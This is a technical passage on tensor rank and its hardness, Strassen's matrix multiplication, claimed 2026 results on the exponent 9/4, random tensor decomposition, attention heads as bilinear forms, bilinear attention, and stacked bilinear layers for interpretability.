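### From filling in a table to tensor rank

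One reduction that shows why tensor rank is hard to compute starts from the problem of filling in a matrix's missing entries so that its rank is as low as possible.

To turn the puzzle into a tensor, let $p$ and $q$ be two input vectors. The first output is the bilinear form $p^\top A_0\, q$, where $A_0$ is the table with zeros in its blanks. For each of the $k$ blanks, we add an output that computes the product $p_iq_j$, where $(i,j)$ is the blank's position. The rank of this tensor is $k$ plus the lowest rank the table can have.

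Suppose the table has rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, \,?)$. The outputs are

$$y_0 = p_1q_1 + 2p_1q_2 + 3p_2q_1, \qquad y_1 = p_2q_2 .$$

With 0 in the blank, the matrix has rank 2, which suggests three products in total. But with 6 in the blank, its rank is 1, and

$$y_0 = (p_1 + 3p_2)(q_1 + 2q_2) - 6\,p_2q_2 .$$

The second output already needs $p_2q_2$, so the first can reuse it at no extra cost, and two products are enough.

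The same reuse works for any table, so the tensor's rank is no higher than the formula gives. It can't be lower either. Given any decomposition with $R$ terms, we can add multiples of the $k$ extra outputs to the first output so that $k$ of the terms cancel, because the extra outputs are linearly independent. This leaves the original table with its blanks filled in some way, written with $R - k$ terms. The lowest possible rank of the table is therefore at most $R - k$.

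An algorithm for tensor rank would thus solve every puzzle of this kind. Filling in the blanks to minimize rank is itself NP-hard because blanks can encode arithmetic. A matrix with rows $(1, s)$ and $(t, w)$ has rank 1 only if $w = st$, so requiring low rank can force one blank to equal the product of two others. With enough such constraints, a matrix can represent a system of equations. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* describes the proof by Schaefer and Štefankovič as a reduction from a restricted version of this minimum-rank problem.

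### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

These results rule out a polynomial-time algorithm for tensor rank unless P = NP, which is still an open question. Claims that a problem takes exponential time need a stronger assumption, commonly the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to $n$ variables to satisfy a list of clauses, each involving three variables. The hypothesis is that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least $2^{cn}$ steps, for some constant $c > 0$.

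OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026 with an algorithm that runs in time $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$, up to a polynomial factor (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation. Both come with proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

Any running-time bound for tensor rank that relied on the hypothesis has therefore lost its support. The bound could still be true because, as Fortnow notes, a false hypothesis can have true consequences. The NP-hardness of tensor rank is unaffected, because the new algorithms still take far more than polynomial time.

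The refutation doesn't provide a faster way to compute tensor rank either. Fortnow notes that it doesn't help with Subset Sum or the Traveling Salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. For tensor rank over the reals, nobody knows a polynomial-time translation into 3-SAT. Even 3-SAT is no faster to solve in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

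### Matrix multiplication

The most studied example of tensor rank is matrix multiplication. Each entry of the product of two $2 \times 2$ matrices, such as $c_{11} = a_{11}b_{11} + a_{12}b_{21}$, is bilinear in the entries of the two matrices. The corresponding $4 \times 4 \times 4$ tensor has eight nonzero entries. Each term of a CP decomposition multiplies a weighted sum of the $a$'s by a weighted sum of the $b$'s, as a hidden unit in a bilinear layer does, so the rank is the smallest number of such multiplications needed to compute the product.

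The usual method takes eight. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

$$\begin{aligned}
m_1 &= (a_{11}+a_{22})(b_{11}+b_{22}) & \qquad m_5 &= (a_{11}+a_{12})\,b_{22} \\
m_2 &= (a_{21}+a_{22})\,b_{11} & m_6 &= (a_{21}-a_{11})(b_{11}+b_{12}) \\
m_3 &= a_{11}(b_{12}-b_{22}) & m_7 &= (a_{12}-a_{22})(b_{21}+b_{22}) \\
m_4 &= a_{22}(b_{21}-b_{11})
\end{aligned}$$

$$c_{11} = m_1+m_4-m_5+m_7, \quad c_{12} = m_3+m_5, \quad c_{21} = m_2+m_4, \quad c_{22} = m_1-m_2+m_3+m_6 .$$

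Winograd proved in 1971 that six multiplications are not enough, so the rank is exactly 7. For larger matrices, we can split each matrix into four blocks and apply the same formulas to the blocks, then to the blocks within them. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices this way takes about $n^{2.81}$ operations instead of $n^3$.

The tensor for multiplying two $3 \times 3$ matrices has 729 entries, only 27 of them nonzero. Laderman found a method with 23 multiplications in 1976, and Bläser proved in 2003 that at least 19 are necessary. The exact minimum was still unknown in 2025, after decades of hand analysis and computer search. By comparison, the tensor for a single layer of the TinyStories model has 134 million entries.

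#### The exponent is 9/4

The exponent $\omega$ describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices grows for large $n$. It is the smallest number such that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the rank of $n \times n$ matrix multiplication grows no faster than $n^{\omega+\varepsilon}$. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains that border rank gives the same exponent. Approximate decompositions with diverging terms can therefore still lead to exact algorithms.

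The best upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent before autumn 2026 was 2.3713. In October, OpenAI lowered it to 9/4 with a proof based on multiplying polynomials. Multiplying two polynomials with $a$ coefficients each ordinarily takes $a^2$ multiplications, but the product has only $2a - 1$ coefficients, and the border rank of the polynomial multiplication tensor is at most $2a - 1$. Amanov and colleagues reproved the result and extended it from the complex numbers to every field.

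Vrana and Zuiddam (2026), in *The asymptotic spectrum of tensors is connected*, restate the bound as a cost of $(2a-1)^{18}$ multiplications for matrices with $a^8$ rows, when averaged over very large powers of the tensor. The exponent is then

$$\frac{18 \log(2a-1)}{8 \log a} = \frac94 \cdot \frac{\log(2a-1)}{\log a},$$

which approaches 9/4 very slowly. It is 2.88 for $a = 10$ and improves on 2.3713 only once $a$ exceeds about 380,000, which corresponds to matrices with more than $10^{44}$ rows.

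In November 2026, OpenAI proved the matching lower bound, so $\omega$ is exactly 9/4 over every field. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the proof, which is by contradiction. A faster algorithm would make it possible to repeatedly compress a certain family of tensor networks, which are large tensors stored as smaller ones joined along shared indices. These networks test whether all the words in a list are different, and a separate theorem limits how far they can be compressed. The proof also shows that multiplying $n \times n$ matrices takes at least $n^{9/4}/2$ multiplications or divisions. For $n = 3$ that means at least six, far below Bläser's lower bound of 19.

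#### A conjecture about unfoldings

The new exponent refutes Strassen's asymptotic rank conjecture, which predicted that a simple matrix calculation would give the cost of large problems. To state it, we combine $k$ copies of a tensor $T$ into one larger third-order tensor, the Kronecker power $T^{\otimes k}$. For $2 \times 2$ matrix multiplication, the result is the tensor for multiplying matrices with $2^k$ rows. The asymptotic rank is the average growth per copy,

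$$\lim_{k \to \infty} \operatorname{rank}(T^{\otimes k})^{1/k} .$$

The general conjecture was that, for every complex third-order tensor, this limit equals the largest rank among the tensor's three unfoldings, the matrices used in Tucker decomposition. For $2 \times 2$ matrix multiplication, each unfolding is a $4 \times 16$ matrix of rank 4, so the conjectured limit is 4. The rank for matrices with $2^k$ rows grows like $2^{\omega k}$, so the true limit is $2^\omega$. The conjecture therefore implied $\omega = 2$, which, according to Maier, many researchers expected. With $\omega = 9/4$, the limit is about 4.76, so the conjecture is false.

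We can compute the rank of each unfolding with an SVD, and that rank is a lower bound on the tensor's rank. For a layer with 512 inputs and outputs, no unfolding has rank above 512. Even if the layer needs all 2,048 of its hidden units, the unfoldings can show only that it needs at least 512. If the refuted conjecture had been true, such a gap would close on average for large powers of the tensor.

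### When the terms are random

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. The tensors in the reduction are built to encode hard problems, and there is no reason to expect a trained layer to contain one. Many researchers therefore study the easier problem of recovering random vectors from a tensor that is a sum of $r$ terms built from them.

Jennrich's algorithm usually succeeds for up to $d$ terms, but larger numbers need other methods. *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares* (Ma, Shi and Steurer, 2016) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for random third-order tensors with more terms than dimensions, up to about $d^{3/2}$ terms, ignoring logarithmic factors. The sum-of-squares method replaces a hard polynomial problem with a larger one that standard convex optimisation can solve, then extracts the vectors from the solution.

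*Average-Case Complexity of Tensor Decomposition for Low-Degree Polynomials* (Wein, 2022) gives evidence that efficient algorithms can't go much further. In its setup, the random vectors have entries of $\pm1$, and one term is slightly larger than the rest so that there is a definite target. Algorithms that compute their answer as a polynomial in the tensor's entries, with degree of order $\log d$, can estimate the largest term when $r$ is well below $d^{3/2}$, but not when it is well above. This result covers only one class of algorithms, so it doesn't prove that every fast algorithm fails, but the class is broad enough to make the threshold credible.

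For $d = 512$, the threshold $d^{3/2}$ is about 11,600. The following summary for random terms combines this threshold with the uniqueness results in the previous section.

| Number of terms, for $d = 512$ | Situation |
|---|---|
| Up to 512 | Unique, and Jennrich's algorithm finds the terms |
| 513 to about 11,600 | Unique, with polynomial-time algorithms for large $d$ |
| About 11,600 to 87,000 | Unique, but probably no efficient algorithm |
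| More than 87,495 | Infinitely many decompositions |

A layer with 2,048 hidden units is at 18% of the threshold of 11,600. This is grounds for optimism but not a guarantee, because the theorems describe what happens as $d$ grows and leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Dividing the threshold by the natural logarithm of 512 lowers it to about 1,860, which is less than 2,048.

The random model also differs from a bilinear layer. The model's terms have the form $v \otimes v \otimes v$, while each hidden unit in the layer has separate input and output vectors, and symmetrisation turns a unit into a block of rank two. Trained weights aren't independent random draws either.

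A larger limitation is that these algorithms recover the terms that generated the tensor. For a bilinear layer, those terms are the hidden units, which researchers already have. Researchers still lack a shorter, approximate description, and success on random tensors doesn't show how to find one. For some tensors, no best approximation with a given number of terms exists.

### Fixing one output direction

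None of these problems arise if we study one output at a time, as Pearce and colleagues do, because the interaction matrix $M_u$ has a rank that is easy to compute and a best approximation with any given number of terms. Finding all its eigenvectors takes on the order of $d^3$ operations, or about 134 million for $d = 512$, which an ordinary computer can do in well under a second.

But studying each output separately doesn't show which products several outputs can share. In 2×2 matrix multiplication, each of the four outputs is a sum of two products, so this approach leads to the usual method with eight multiplications and doesn't reveal that seven are enough. The table-filling reduction is hard for the same reason, since it requires choosing products that work for several outputs at once.

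Fewer products don't always make a better explanation. Each of the eight ordinary products multiplies one entry from each matrix, which is easier to understand than Strassen's $m_1$. But a trained layer that multiplied $2 \times 2$ matrices with only seven hidden units couldn't compute those eight products separately. An analysis of each output would then describe the layer's function correctly but wouldn't show how the computation is split among the hidden units.

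## Attention heads as bilinear forms, and attention without softmax

A bilinear MLP layer multiplies two linear functions of the same vector, while an attention head compares the vectors of two different tokens. Much of the algebra carries over, but the antisymmetric part of the weights, which has no effect in the MLP layer, affects the result in attention. The algebra does not extend past the softmax unless we replace the softmax with another multiplication.

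### The score between two tokens

Let $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ be one head's query, key and value matrices. Each maps a vector of length $d$ to one of length $d_h$, the head dimension. Leaving out the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$, the score that token $i$ gives token $j$ is

$$q_i \cdot k_j = (W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

A bilinear form is a function that is linear in each of two vectors separately. In GPT-2 small, $W_{QK}$ has 768 rows and columns, but its rank is at most 64, the head dimension.

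Any such matrix is the sum of a symmetric part $S$ and an antisymmetric part $A$. In an MLP layer, $A$ has no effect because $x^\top A x = 0$. Here the two vectors usually differ, and $x_i^\top A x_j$ can be any number. Suppose nouns have the vector $(1,0)$, adjectives have $(0,1)$, and a head makes nouns attend to adjectives:

$$W_{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{S} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} .$$

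The score is 1 when a noun attends to an adjective and 0 when an adjective attends to a noun. The symmetric part of the bilinear form alone would make both scores ½. The antisymmetric part adds ½ to the first score and subtracts ½ from the second, so it accounts for the whole difference between the two directions. It contributes nothing when a token attends to itself.

### How position enters the score

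*On Attention Heads and Bilinear Forms* (O'Desky, 2026) compares the common position encodings by the part of the score they change. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token, which contributes linear and constant terms but leaves $W_{QK}$ the same at every distance. ALiBi, used in the BLOOM models, only subtracts a fixed multiple of the distance from the score.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE), as noted earlier, makes the form itself depend on distance. It splits queries and keys into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If $R$ is the rotation for one step, the score at distance $i-j$ is

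$$x_i^\top\, W_Q^\top R^{-(i-j)}\, W_K\, x_j .$$

With $d_h = 128$ and the usual settings, the fastest pair turns by one radian per token, and the slowest takes about 54,000 tokens for a full turn.

RoPE can change the bilinear form drastically with the distance between tokens. For example, let $d = d_h = 2$ and let $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both be the identity. At distance zero the form is the identity, and identical tokens score highest. After a quarter turn it is purely antisymmetric, and identical tokens score zero. After half a turn it is minus the identity, and identical tokens score lowest. Analyzing a RoPE head at distance zero may therefore be of little use for predicting how it treats distant tokens.

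### Why a single query direction means nothing

The gauge freedom that makes *TensorLLM*'s stack ambiguous also affects single directions. If we replace $W_Q$ with $GW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(G^{-1})^\top W_K$, for any invertible $d_h \times d_h$ matrix $G$, every score stays the same. With $d_h = 2$, for example,

$$q_1k_1 + q_2k_2 = (q_1 + q_2)\,k_1 + q_2\,(k_2 - k_1) .$$

If we replace the first query coordinate $q_1$ with $q_1 + q_2$ and the second key coordinate $k_2$ with $k_2 - k_1$, the head's output stays the same. A label for one row of $W_Q$ therefore describes an arbitrary choice of coordinates made during training.

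The same failure of uniqueness arises in CP decomposition when several hidden units share an output vector. A head's score is a single number, the sum of $d_h$ products, so it does not determine the individual products. The scores determine only $W_{QK}$ and what we can compute from it, including its singular values, its eigenvalues and the two subspaces from which the head reads queries and keys.

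The values have their own version of this freedom. If $W_O$ is the head's output matrix, its contribution at position $i$ is

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V ,$$

and we can insert any $G$ and its inverse between $W_O$ and $W_V$.

RoPE removes most of the freedom in queries and keys, because $G$ must commute with the rotations. If every pair of coordinates rotates at a different speed, $G$ can only rotate and rescale each pair separately. For $d_h = 128$, that leaves 128 free parameters instead of 16,384. The division of query coordinates into pairs is therefore fixed, although the choice of axes within each pair is still arbitrary.

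*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that ignoring this freedom can lead to poor pruning decisions. Engineers sometimes choose which heads to remove by gradient size, which measures how sensitive the training loss is to each weight. Multiplying $W_Q$ by $c$ and dividing $W_K$ by $c$ leaves all predictions unchanged, but it divides the gradient of $W_Q$ by $c$ and multiplies that of $W_K$ by $c$. Kim wrote one sentiment classifier in two equivalent ways and used this ranking to remove 22 heads from each. The two selections differed in four heads. One pruned model reached 94.84% accuracy and the other 50.92%, which is about chance. This was the largest gap in 14 such tests, but rankings changed even under the mildest rescalings Kim tried.

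The choice of coordinates for the residual stream also matters. Rotating the coordinates preserves the eigenvalues and singular values of both $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$. Stretching them preserves the eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$, because $W_{OV}$ maps the stream to itself, but generally changes its singular values. For the symmetric part of $W_{QK}$, as for an interaction matrix, stretching preserves only the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues.

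### All heads in one tensor, and one head in four indices

Tucker Attention factorises a third-order tensor whose slices are the matrices $W_{QK}$ of a layer's heads. Contracting this tensor with $x_i$ and $x_j$ gives the scores of all heads at once. The tensor resembles the bilinear tensor $B$, with heads in place of outputs, but we can't symmetrise it because the two inputs are different tokens.

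Tarasov and colleagues also describe a larger stack with indices for layer, head and matrix type (query, key, value or output). This helps compression methods share factors between layers, but the stack has the same ambiguity as *TensorLLM*'s.

A single head needs four indices once we include the values. Suppose for the moment that the scores serve directly as attention weights. Output $k$ is then

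$$\sum_j \sum_{a,b,c} (W_{QK})_{ab}\,(W_{OV})_{kc}\; (x_i)_a\, (x_j)_b\, (x_j)_c .$$

The weight tensor has one index for the output, one for the attending token, and two for the attended token, because the attended token supplies both a key and a value. In GPT-2 small the tensor would have 348 billion entries, but the head has only 196,608 parameters. The tensor is the outer product of two matrices, which limits what the head can do.

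Elhage and colleagues found this limit in the mistakes of small models without MLP layers. A head that attends from "in" or "at" back to "keep" can help complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". One matrix controls how strongly "in" and "at" attend to "keep", and a separate matrix controls how much more likely "keep" makes "mind" and "bay", so the head also makes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often saw such cases, which they call bugs.

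### A test for copying heads

The same work contains an early attempt to recognise a head's function from eigenvalues. Let $W_E$ be the embedding matrix and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ shows how attending to each token changes the score of every possible next token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this matrix has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read, so Elhage and colleagues looked for a summary.

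If a combination of tokens is an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, attending to it raises the scores of those same tokens, which is a form of copying. A random matrix would have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, and many complex ones. In a one-layer model with 12 heads, 10 had eigenvalues that indicated significant copying, and inspecting the matrices gave the same result.

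The test can fail for individual tokens. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own score. Because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, positive eigenvalues guarantee copying only on average. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the test as strong evidence rather than proof.

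They then applied it to induction heads, which continue repeated text. If "Ralph said" appeared earlier and the current token is "Ralph", an induction head attends to "said" and raises its score. This takes two layers. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of "said" also carries a trace of "Ralph". The second head's score then contains the term

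$$x_i^\top\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, x_{j-1} ,$$

where $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ belongs to the first head. For this to detect a match, the product should have mostly positive eigenvalues when we express it in terms of tokens, and so should the second head's own copying matrix. All the induction heads met both conditions. Elhage and colleagues had picked out these heads for the size of the product, which doesn't determine the signs of its eigenvalues, so the result is a real test of the explanation. The heads also worked on repeated sequences of random tokens.

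The notes *Query-Key and Output-Value Circuits* list two follow-up studies. Olsson and colleagues examined induction heads further in 2022, and McDougall and colleagues described a head in 2023 that suppresses predictions of repeated tokens, the reverse of copying.

### Half the eigenvalues are always negative

Researchers studying query-key matrices took longer to distinguish the effects of training from those of the architecture. In 2025, Migliarini examined a GPT-2 head that seemed to suppress attention from a token to itself. Of the 64 largest eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the head's query-key matrix, 33 were negative, and he suggested that these caused the behaviour.

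O'Desky checked all 9,512 heads in 14 language models and found that the symmetric part of each had exactly $2d_h$ nonzero eigenvalues, half positive and half negative. The GPT-2 head has 64 of each, and the count of 33 included only the largest eigenvalues. O'Desky proved that this balance follows from the architecture whenever the rows of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are all linearly independent, which is true of almost all weights if $d_h$ is at most half of $d$.

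We can see why by turning each product into two squares:

$$x^\top S x = \sum_{m=1}^{d_h} q_m k_m = \tfrac14 \sum_{m=1}^{d_h} (q_m + k_m)^2 - \tfrac14 \sum_{m=1}^{d_h} (q_m - k_m)^2 .$$

Here $q_m$ and $k_m$ are the query and key coordinates of the same token. The right-hand side contains $d_h$ positive and $d_h$ negative squares of independent linear functions. By Sylvester's law of inertia, the numbers of positive and negative squares are the same however a quadratic form is written as a signed sum of independent squares. The eigendecomposition is one such sum, so the form has $d_h$ positive and $d_h$ negative eigenvalues. For $d_h = 1$, this is the earlier result that any single hidden unit has one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

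The presence of negative eigenvalues therefore can't explain what is special about one head, but their sizes still could, because the theorem fixes only the counts.

### The profile of a head

To compare sizes, O'Desky summarises each head with four numbers. Scale $W_{QK}$ so that its squared entries add up to 1. List the positive eigenvalues of $S$ from largest to smallest as $\lambda^+_m$, and the absolute values of the negative ones as $\lambda^-_m$. The four numbers are never negative and also add up to 1:

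| Part of the profile | Definition |
|---|---|
| Antisymmetric | Sum of the squared entries of $A$ |
| Balanced | $2\sum_m \lambda^+_m \lambda^-_m$ |
| Positive excess | Sum of $(\lambda^+_m - \lambda^-_m)^2$ where $\lambda^+_m$ is larger |
| Negative excess | The same sum where $\lambda^-_m$ is larger |

The noun-adjective head has the profile (½, ½, 0, 0). The profiles of random matrices of realistic size cluster tightly around the same point, so departures from it reflect training.

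One departure is a preference for symmetry. In a random head, the symmetric part holds about half of the total. Between 76% and 99% of each model's heads were above that baseline, in line with earlier findings by Saponati and colleagues. O'Desky also sorted heads by their symmetric part, counting a head as balanced if the two excesses made up at most 2% of it:

| Model | Positive excess | Balanced | Negative excess |
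|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 36.8% | 34.0% | 29.2% |
| OPT-6.7B | 78.7% | 15.9% | 5.4% |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 23.2% | 55.2% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 36.8% | 53.8% | 9.5% |
| All 14 models | 57.4% | 28.5% | 14.1% |

The sum of the eigenvalues determines a token's attention score with itself, averaged over all directions. A head with a positive excess should therefore tend to favour tokens similar to the attending one. But real token vectors aren't spread evenly over all directions, and O'Desky says that these measures don't identify what a head computes. For Mistral, which uses RoPE, they also apply only to a relative distance of zero between tokens.

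Strangely, trained heads in 13 of the 14 models have profiles close to those of rank-one matrices, in which the antisymmetric and balanced parts are equal and at most one of the excesses is nonzero. But the heads themselves are not close to rank one. Their median is 48.5 on a measure that equals 1 for a rank-one matrix and $d_h$ when all singular values are equal.

O'Desky partly explains this. In trained heads, the sorted list of negative eigenvalues is roughly a multiple of the sorted list of positive ones, with a median error of 13%. One list is therefore larger at almost every position, which leaves only one excess. It is still unknown why the lists are proportional and why the antisymmetric part matches the balanced part.

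### What the softmax blocks

All of these results concern attention scores before the softmax. After the softmax, each attention weight depends on the scores of every token the query can attend to. We can read from $W_{QK}$ that "keep" gets a high score from "in", but not how much attention it receives, because another token may score higher.

Scores from different attending tokens aren't directly comparable. Adding 5 to all of one token's scores leaves its attention weights unchanged, so a large entry in one row of a score table may matter less than a small entry in another. Elhage and colleagues note that there is no clearly right way to normalise the scores.

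Depth makes this worse, because the second layer's input contains the first layer's attention weights, which have no polynomial expansion. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues identify such operations between layers as the main obstacle to computing a whole network's properties from its weights. An attention-only model becomes linear in its tokens when its attention weights are held fixed, as in the path expansion. *TensorLens* (2026) extends this idea to complete transformers, but only for one input at a time.

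### Replacing the softmax with a second score

Bilinear attention gives each head two sets of queries and keys and multiplies their scores:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} (q_i \cdot k_j)\,(q'_i \cdot k'_j)\; v_j .$$

Each score has degree two because each of its terms multiplies an entry of $x_i$ by an entry of $x_j$. The product of two scores has degree four, and multiplying by the value $v_j$ raises the degree to five. The head's weight tensor so has six indices: one for the output, two for the attending token and three for the attended token. It is the outer product of the two score matrices and $W_{OV}$.

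The causal mask and RoPE both keep the layer polynomial, because the mask only removes later positions from the sum and RoPE only applies fixed rotations. Ordinary normalisation makes the layer non-polynomial, because it divides each vector by its own length. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer model with bilinear attention on about 3.9 billion tokens of text. They normalised only once, just before the unembedding, by dividing the whole sequence by a number computed from its first token.

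Multiplying the scores works like a soft AND, since a token gets a large weight only if both scores are large. But two large negative scores also give a large positive weight, and if only one score is negative, the weight is negative, which can't happen with softmax. The weights also don't have to add up to 1, so the output can grow with the length of the text.

Bilinear attention patterns also tend to be denser than softmax patterns, because a product of two scores grows much more slowly than an exponential. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 10 and 999 others have a score of 1. Softmax gives the relevant token 89% of the attention. Bilinear attention multiplies two scores, and if both have these values, the relevant token gets a weight of 100 and the others get a total of 999, so its share is 9%. The irrelevant scores would have to fall to 0.1 for its share to reach 91%. With denser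 patterns, an explanation of one output may have to account for many small contributions, so a head that is easier to analyse algebraically could be harder to summarise.

### Cost and rank

With softmax, every token has to compare itself with every earlier one, so the work for $n$ tokens grows with $n^2$. Bilinear attention can avoid this because a product of two dot products is itself a dot product:

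$$(q \cdot k)(q' \cdot k') = \sum_{a,b} (q_a q'_b)(k_a k'_b) = (q \otimes q') \cdot (k \otimes k') .$$

Here $q \otimes q'$ is the list of all $d_h^2$ products of an entry of $q$ with an entry of $q'$. For $q = (1,2)$, $k = (3,1)$, $q' = (2,1)$ and $k' = (1,1)$, the scores $q \cdot k$ and $q' \cdot k'$ are 5 and 3, and their product is 15. The vectors $q \otimes q' = (2,1,4,2)$ and $k \otimes k' = (3,3,1,1)$ also have dot product 15. The row-wise Kronecker product applies $\otimes$ to each pair of corresponding rows in the two query matrices, and likewise in the two key matrices.

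The attending token now appears in only one factor, so we can take it out of the sum:

$$\text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} v_j\, (k_j \otimes k'_j)^\top\Big)\,(q_i \otimes q'_i) .$$

The bracket is a matrix with $d_h^3$ entries. Each new token adds one term to it, so there is no need to revisit earlier tokens. The number of operations grows as $n d_h^3$ instead of $n^2 d_h$, so the running sum needs fewer operations once $n$ exceeds $d_h^2$, which is 16,384 tokens for $d_h = 128$. At a million tokens, it needs about 61 times fewer, although actual speed also depends on the hardware and software.

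Bilinear attention is a form of linear attention, which replaces the softmax with functions that split in this way. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (2025) reports that earlier forms of linear attention were less accurate than softmax attention.

The shortcut limits expressiveness. Without the mask, the table of weights between $n$ tokens is a product of an $n \times d_h^2$ matrix and a $d_h^2 \times n$ matrix, so its rank is at most $d_h^2$. Softmax has no such limit, because exponentiating the entries of a low-rank matrix can produce one of full rank. The mask can raise the rank of the whole table, but a block that links later tokens to earlier ones still has rank at most $d_h^2$.

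The limit on rank can matter for induction. Suppose a passage of $n$ tokens occurs twice, and each token of the second copy should attend to exactly one token of the first. The block of weights between the copies then has rank $n$, so a single head can do this perfectly only if $n \le d_h^2$. In the model of Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, $d_h$ is 32 and texts have 512 tokens, well below the limit of 1,024. For $d_h = 128$, the limit is 16,384 tokens, which is also the length at which the running sum starts to save work. Both the savings and the restriction therefore arise in long texts, though a lower rank may be enough for a head that attends only approximately to the right tokens.

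### A gated MLP as attention with one-dimensional scores

The two kinds of bilinear layer are closely related. *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* (Breslow, 2026) starts from an older view of the MLP layer as a memory, in which each hidden unit compares the input with a fixed key and then adds a fixed value to the output. Transforming the input into a query first doesn't make the layer more expressive, because the keys can absorb the transformation. The layer becomes more expressive only if the keys also depend on the input. Hidden unit $h$ then computes a score $x^\top M_h x$ with its own $d \times d$ matrix $M_h$.

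Storing a full matrix for every unit would take too much memory. If each matrix has rank one, so that $M_h = l_h r_h^\top$, the score becomes $(l_h \cdot x)(r_h \cdot x)$, which is the hidden unit of a bilinear MLP layer. The rows of $L$ act as queries, the rows of $R$ as keys and the columns of $D$ as values. Breslow's "attention" runs over hidden units and moves no information between tokens. Both inputs to the score are the same vector, so the antisymmetric part of $M_h$ again disappears.

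SwiGLU applies the swish function to only one of the two factors, which removes some of the gauge freedom. If a unit's factors are 1 and 2, a bilinear layer returns 2 in either order. SwiGLU returns 1.46 if the swish applies to the 1 and 1.76 if it applies to the 2. Doubling one factor and halving the other also changes SwiGLU's output. Breslow shows that, in general, swapping the factors preserves the output only if a linear function replaces swish.

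Breslow suggests that breaking these symmetries may help explain why gated layers work well, but offers no experiments. Shazeer's results give the idea limited support at best, since the bilinear layer keeps both symmetries and still came close to SwiGLU. The comparison also suggests an untested design between the two extremes, in which each hidden unit's matrix has rank 2 or more, similar to the larger blocks suggested earlier as an alternative to CP terms.

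## Stacked bilinear layers as one large tensor

Language models have dozens of layers, and a method that reads one layer at a time can miss what several of them compute together. Two bilinear layers in a row still only multiply and add, so the pair has a tensor of its own. Suppose the first layer has tensor $B$ and output $y$, and the second has tensor $C$ and output $z$. Then

$$z_m = \sum_{k,l} C_{mkl}\, y_k y_l = \sum_{i,j,i',j'} \Big(\sum_{k,l} C_{mkl}\, B_{kij}\, B_{li'j'}\Big)\, x_i x_j x_{i'} x_{j'} .$$

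Each output is a polynomial of degree four, and the bracketed expression is a tensor with one output index and four input indices. Each further layer multiplies pairs of the previous layer's outputs, which doubles the degree. A stack of $L$ layers therefore has degree $2^L$, and its tensor has $d^{2^L}$ entries per output. The table assumes $d = 512$ and 2,048 hidden units per layer.

| Layers | Degree | Tensor entries per output | Numbers in the weight matrices |
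|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 262,144 | 3.1 million |
| 2 | 4 | 69 billion | 6.3 million |
| 3 | 8 | $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ | 9.4 million |

Symmetrising over all eight input indices still leaves about $1.2 \times 10^{17}$ distinct entries per output, so nobody can write the three-layer tensor down.

### A tree of repeated layers

The bracket in the formula contains only two small tensors, $C$ once and $B$ twice. We can picture it as a tree with the output at the root and copies of the input at the leaves. In a three-layer tree, the third layer appears once, the second twice, the first four times and the input eight times. All copies of a layer share weights, so we need to store each layer only once.

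This is a tensor network shaped like a tree. The tree shape lets us compute the inner product of two such networks, and the SVD of the whole tensor at any connection inside it, without expanding either network into a full tensor.

Residual connections also fit into the tree. The sum $x + B(x,x)$ mixes terms of degree one and two, but the constant 1 that absorbs biases also lets us write the linear terms as quadratic ones, because $x_i = 1 \cdot x_i$ is a product of two entries of $(1, x)$. This takes one extra hidden unit per dimension to carry the input forward and one more to carry the constant. A residual layer with 512 dimensions and 2,048 hidden units becomes an ordinary bilinear layer with 2,561 hidden units.

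Listing the routes through a residual network separately is much worse. If one layer's result is a sum of $T$ terms, the next layer's is a sum of $T + T^2$, so a single term becomes 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 terms over four layers. Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, expects any analysis that splits a network into polynomial terms to fail because of this growth.

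### Where normalisation fits

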